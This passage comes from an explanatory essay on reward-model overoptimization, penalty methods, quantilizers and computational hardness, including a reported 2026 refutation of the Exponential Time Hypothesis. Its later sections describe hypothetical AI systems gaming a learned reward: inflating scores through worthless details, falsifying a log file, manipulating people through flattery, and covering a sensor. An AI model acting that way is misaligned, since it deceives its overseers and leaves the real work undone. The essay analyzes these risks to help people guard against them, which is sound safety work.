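Without a penalty, optimization made every system worse than its base policy. The best penalties prevented this and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 21% in pandemic policy. A developer might do less well, because choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. They did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

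### Pessimism at the moment of choice

Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty when the system chooses among its responses. Their method multiplies each response's original probability by (r̂ − λ)/β, where r̂ is the response's learned reward, and rejects responses with r̂ below λ. The developer picks β, and the method sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before. With β = 0.01, a one-in-a-million response ends up with at most about a one in 10,000 chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has nearly the same limit. Under a KL penalty with the same coefficient, the factor could be as large as e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

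Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, the regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²). No method can guarantee a better bound, except by a constant factor. With the earlier values of C and ε², this expression is 0.003, compared with 0.04 for best-of-N with the best number of drafts. Once β is fixed, more drafts never weaken the guarantee. But the best β depends on how accurate the learned reward is and how rare good responses are, and the developer may know neither.

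On school maths with the weakest reward model, the pessimistic method raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, the pessimistic method seemed to do slightly worse than best-of-8,192, gaining 12.4% instead of 13.1%, but the difference is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues report results for the best β they tried, so a developer who had to choose β in advance might do worse.

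### Reasons to relax the limits

All these limits have a setting that trades safety for performance. *Explained simply*, a LessWrong post about quantilizers, presents this as an advantage because developers can adjust the fraction to their tolerance for risk. But developers would usually see the gain in performance immediately, while the added risk might not show up in testing. If a system causes harm once in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

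Developers who compete on results have the strongest reason to relax a limit when the best plans are far better than the rest. When quality follows a bell curve, going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.0001 raises the average from 2.67 to 3.96. But in a search for new drugs, a few candidates may be worth far more than the others. If the chance that a plan is worth more than x is 1/x², the same change raises the average from 20 to 200 when the learned reward is accurate. In both cases, the limit on harm rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

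Relaxing a limit can also be justified. In Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty by about two thirds. The proof still holds with the weaker penalty if r is accurate. But small mistakes in r matter more as r gets closer to 1. If the developer believes that r is 0.99 but it is really 0.97, the penalty should be about 70% larger than the one they chose.

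## Do worst-case hardness results apply to real value learning?

A reader of 27chaos's post objected in 2015 that complexity theorists construct hard instances on purpose, whereas nobody designed human values to be hard to learn. This objection applies to all the NP-hardness theorems about fitting rewards to choices, because they concern worst cases. It is a good reason to doubt that those theorems describe the training of real reward models, but it is much weaker once a system starts searching for plans that the trained model scores highly.

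### Worst-case, average-case and planted instances

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs. It is hard on average if every fast method fails on a noticeable share of inputs drawn from a given distribution, so a problem can be hard under one distribution and easy under another. In a planted instance, somebody picks a solution and then generates a random input around it.

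The standard planted problem is to find a hidden group of people who are all friends with each other. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends, for which nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. The planted version starts with 10,000 people, where each pair are friends with probability 1/2. Someone then picks a secret group and makes all its members friends.

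If the group has 1,000 members, each member has about 5,500 friends, while everyone else has about 5,000. Chance typically shifts these counts by about 50, so counting friends reveals the group. If the group has 30 members, each has only about 15 extra friends, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation. Yet the group is almost certainly the only one of its size, because the largest group that arises by chance has about 21 members. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) lists finding such a group among the problems where the data contain enough information but no efficient method is known.

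A problem that is hard on average is also hard in the worst case, since a method that worked on every input would work on typical ones. Complexity theorists have no general proof of the converse for NP-hard problems. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2003 that one common kind of reduction cannot be used to prove it unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false. The hard inputs cannot be extremely scarce, because if a fast method failed on only n³ inputs of each length n, a programmer could make it work on all of them by adding a table of the missing answers. But hard inputs can still be rare, since 100³ is a million and there are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits.

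Researchers have proved that, for some lattice problems, a fast method for random instances would solve every instance. Tiegel's result on weighted sums of features relies on reductions of this kind, so its hard datasets are random samples rather than sets arranged point by point. But the samples come from an artificial, layered distribution, and we have no particular reason to expect people's choices to resemble it.

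In unique games, typical instances can differ greatly from the worst ones. Suppose someone draws a random network with many edges at each node, hides a labelling in it and alters 1% of the rules at random. Such networks are well connected, so the fast method that Lipton describes can find a labelling that obeys most of the rules. Random versions of Håstad's equations seem much harder, and Daniely's theorem assumes that they are. Both problems are NP-hard, so a developer can't predict from NP-hardness alone what to expect from typical data.

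### How closely real feedback resembles the hard constructions

The hard datasets contain few contradictory choices, but these are placed so that a good reward is hard to find. Annotators' mistakes are also correlated, but they often follow simple patterns, such as a preference for longer answers. Such a pattern makes the learned reward wrong but not slow to compute, because length becomes one more feature to weight in the fit. A saboteur could place contradictions as carefully as a complexity theorist does, but would probably gain more by teaching the system a wrong reward than by making a good one hard to find.

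Real comparisons are sparse, like those in the hard ranking lists, but extreme sparsity makes ranking easier because it leaves few cycles. It also makes weighted sums easier to fit. If a developer has 5,000 comparisons and 10,000 features, and no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some weights fit every choice and linear programming finds them quickly. With so little data, however, the weights predict poorly on new plans.

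Preference cycles occur in groups. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three outcomes A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Because the annotators disagree, the best single ranking agrees with only 5/9 of all their answers, but a computer can find it by checking the six possible rankings. In a hard list, by contrast, some ranking agrees with 99% of the choices, but no fast method can reliably find one that agrees with 51%.

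If a reward model agrees with 75% of choices it has not seen, its dataset is clearly not a worst case in which even 51% is out of reach. Whether 75% is close to the best possible is harder to tell. Suppose people who answer the same question twice agree with themselves 82% of the time. If each answer independently matches the person's usual view with the same probability, that probability is 90%, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. No predictor can then exceed 90% on average. The gap between 75% and 90% might come from too little data, missing features, or training that failed to find a better fit, and accuracy figures alone can't show which.

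### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A theorem about how running time grows can be true but irrelevant to every input that fits in a computer. Complexity theorists got an example of this in October 2026.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n), times the length of the formula. Under ETH, later algorithms could lower the 0.69, but not below c.

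There is no such floor. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a fixed power of the formula's size times

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. Because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c. An Anthropic model independently found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a formal proof in Lean. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

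The improvement appears only when n is extremely large. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still 0.75n when n is 2⁶⁴. It falls to n/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The actual algorithm improves more slowly than this formula suggests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that its best version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On a formula with 100 variables, exhaustive search may have to try about 10³⁰ assignments, while the 1985 algorithm needs around 10²¹ steps, ignoring the factor for the formula's length.

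Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new clause after each dead end in the search so that the solver does not repeat it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

Hardness theorems can be just as remote from practice. The translation behind the Unique Games theorem could turn even a small formula into a game too large for anyone to write down. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about a dataset with a million comparisons, which may be easy or hard for other reasons.

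### Which bounds survive

NP-hardness results, including the ranking theorem and Feldman and colleagues' theorem on weighted sums, still hold after the refutation because they assume only that P ≠ NP. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict that assumption, since its running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of n.

The proofs of results that assume ETH are valid, but they start from a false statement and so no longer support their conclusions. Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true. However, some are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that vertex cover and independent set inherit algorithms faster than 2^(cn) for every c. It also gives examples that do not seem to inherit one, such as problems in which the chosen nodes must form a connected network. The natural way to describe a connected solution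 in a formula takes about n · log n variables. The extra factor of log n outweighs the saving of roughly √(log n), so the new algorithm gives no speedup.

The refutation does not weaken the limits that Balkanski and colleagues proved on optimization from samples, or those that Singer and Vondrák proved on search with small errors, because these results count samples or queries and assume nothing about computing time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes more generally that the refutation shows the value of lower bounds that need no hypothesis.

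ETH's failure did not refute the lattice and random-equation assumptions on which the case against neural network predictors depends. But researchers had relied on ETH for more than two decades before it failed, which is a reason to be less confident in other assumptions that a problem takes nearly exponential time.

### Reinforcement learning with linear features

The refutation changes what researchers can claim about how hard it is to act well. Suppose a system makes decisions over H steps and knows d features of each situation. The long-run value of every situation and action, if the system acts perfectly afterwards, is an exact weighted sum of these features, but the system does not know the weights. This problem is statistically manageable because the number of samples required grows only polynomially with d and H.

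Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that the computation is still hard. Even with two actions per step and fully predictable effects, no fast randomized algorithm can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the best unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever giving a false "yes" and with a limited chance of giving a false "no". Since RP includes everything in P, assuming NP ≠ RP is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

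Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into a game:

1. Each situation in the game is an assignment of true and false to the variables.
2. The system sees a clause that the assignment breaks and has to flip one of its three variables. At least one of the flips brings the assignment closer to the solution.
3. The system gets a large reward if it reaches the solution. If it runs out of steps, it gets a reward with a tiny probability that depends on how close it came.

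A system that plays well therefore finds the solution, which is the hard part of 3-SAT. The hardness depends on the final reward being random. If the game gave the tiny average reward every time, the system could calculate its distance from the solution, but with random rewards it almost always receives zero. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that with exact rewards the problem takes only about d · H steps.

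The 2023 paper strengthens the bound by proving that the running time must grow exponentially with roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. If both are 100 million, the fourth root is 100, and e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³. But the proof assumes the randomized ETH, which extends the hypothesis to algorithms that make random choices and may err up to a third of the time. An algorithm that makes no random choices and never errs is a special case, so the refutation applies to this version too.

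*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) proves both kinds of bound for a related problem, in which the features describe the value of every policy in a given set and the system has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set.

| Problem | What the theorem rules out | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear best-play values (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | Polynomial time | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
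| Linear best-play values (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | Less than exponential time in about the fourth root of d or H | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |
| Policies that always take the top-scoring action (Karimi and Tan) | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Policies that choose partly at random (Karimi and Tan) | Less than exponential time in about the cube root of d | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |

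The exponential bounds may be repairable. The 2023 reduction still turns a fast enough reinforcement learning method into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Suppose that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n/(log n)ᵏ) steps for some fixed k, even with randomness, which is compatible with OpenAI's running time. Nearly the same bound should then follow, because the original bound already leaves out powers of log d.

In all these problems the environment supplies the rewards, so the hardness comes from finding a good policy, not from learning what people value. Kane and colleagues also suggest that stronger assumptions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the rest, can make efficient methods possible.

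### Neural networks that train anyway

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with three units can fit a given set of examples. Developers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about. He adds that researchers have no real idea why these networks are so powerful.

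Part of the explanation is that developers solve a different problem from the one in the theorem. Blum and Rivest fixed the size of the network, but a developer whose network fits badly can use a larger one. A model with enough parameters can fit data that a smaller one can't, as in the example with 10,000 features and 5,000 comparisons. Natural data also seem to have regularities that the worst cases lack.

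This is direct evidence about reward models, which are neural networks trained on human choices. It suggests that computational hardness rarely prevents developers from fitting one. But it is evidence about average error, because developers judge a network by how well it predicts data similar to its training data. A network that does well by this measure can still fail on inputs found by searching for its errors. For example, an image classifier that labels almost all ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel one that someone has altered to mislead it, even when the changes are too small for people to notice.

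### Learning from nature, acting under search

The difference between typical and deliberately chosen inputs suggests an asymmetry between learning a reward and acting on it, though this is an inference from the results above, not a published theorem. The learning problem comes from people and their circumstances, which don't tend to produce worst cases. A strong optimizer acting on the learned reward chooses that reward's inputs itself, searching for those with the highest scores. It therefore favors plans whose scores are raised by errors, even though it isn't searching for errors.

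Suppose a system can either deliver a real benefit worth 5, which the learned reward scores correctly, or adjust 10,000 details that nobody cares about. Each detail has two settings, +1 and −1. Every detail should have a weight of 0, but because of noise in the data, each gets a learned weight of 0.001 or −0.001.

In ordinary plans the details are set at random, so the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. The chance that they add up to 5 is below one in 10⁵⁰⁰, so random testing would not find such a case. But a system that sets every detail to match the sign of its weight gets a score of 10 for a worthless plan, and it ranks that plan above the real benefit. The regret is 5, even though the learning problem was easy and the fit was good on typical plans.

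Nobody designed human values to be hard to learn, which is reassuring about the fitting stage but offers no protection at the acting stage. The two stages also affect each other. Having people compare plans the system proposes can correct some errors, but the data are then no longer a sample of ordinary life. Learning could become harder if the system steers people towards comparisons they judge badly.

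An optimizer is still less dangerous than a true adversary. It picks an overrated plan only if that plan outscores every good plan it has found. If the real benefit had been worth 20, the system would have delivered it, and the errors in the weights would have done no harm.

### Hardness as a limit on the AI system

Computational hardness limits AI systems as well as their developers. If the plan with the highest learned reward is harmful, the system may never find it because the search is infeasible. Some readers of 27chaos's post argued that a system that cannot feasibly predict what people want should also struggle to manipulate them, and that NP-hard tasks such as circuit design might slow its attempts to improve itself.

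This is correct for some flaws. If a plan is overrated only when 300 yes-or-no decisions all take particular values, and nothing in the learned reward guides the search towards those values, a search that examines a billion plans has less than one chance in 10⁸⁰ of finding it. In Singer and Vondrák's example with 100,000 dials, the same difficulty also prevents the system from finding good plans.

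But a system can do harm without finding the optimum, as long as some flaw is easy to find and scores higher than the alternatives. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to set the 10,000 details, yet a system that can read the weights finds the worst one in 10,000 simple steps. Similarly, a system that can manipulate someone through flattery doesn't need a full model of their desires. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training with no penalty made all four systems behave worse than they did at the start, so finding a harmful flaw did not take an unusually powerful search.

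Hardness can even cause harm that an unlimited optimizer would avoid, because a limited search may find a way to cheat more easily than a good plan. Suppose a task amounts to satisfying Håstad's equations, and some plan satisfies 99% of them. The learned reward is the share recorded as satisfied in a log file, and a crude trick can set that figure to 60% without doing any of the work. An unlimited optimizer would find the 99% plan. A system restricted to fast methods may satisfy only about 50% of the equations by doing the work, so it would choose the trick.

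Hardness may also restrict AI systems less in practice than the theorems suggest. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that people would still need P = NP to solve. Heuristics and neural networks already do well on many problems other than codebreaking. Later systems may therefore easily find flaws that today's systems cannot, even if P ≠ NP.

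Developers can use the same tools to search the learned reward for flaws before deployment, and they can often find the ones that a system could find easily. But the system needs only one flaw that they missed, and it may search for longer or with better methods.

Codes are the exception because people design them to be hard. A secret key is a planted solution, and cryptographers choose the distribution of keys so that typical instances resist every known attack. Developers can use this by having each sensor sign its readings, for example, so that a system without the key cannot forge them. That would block some ways of falsifying a log, but the system could still cover the sensor.
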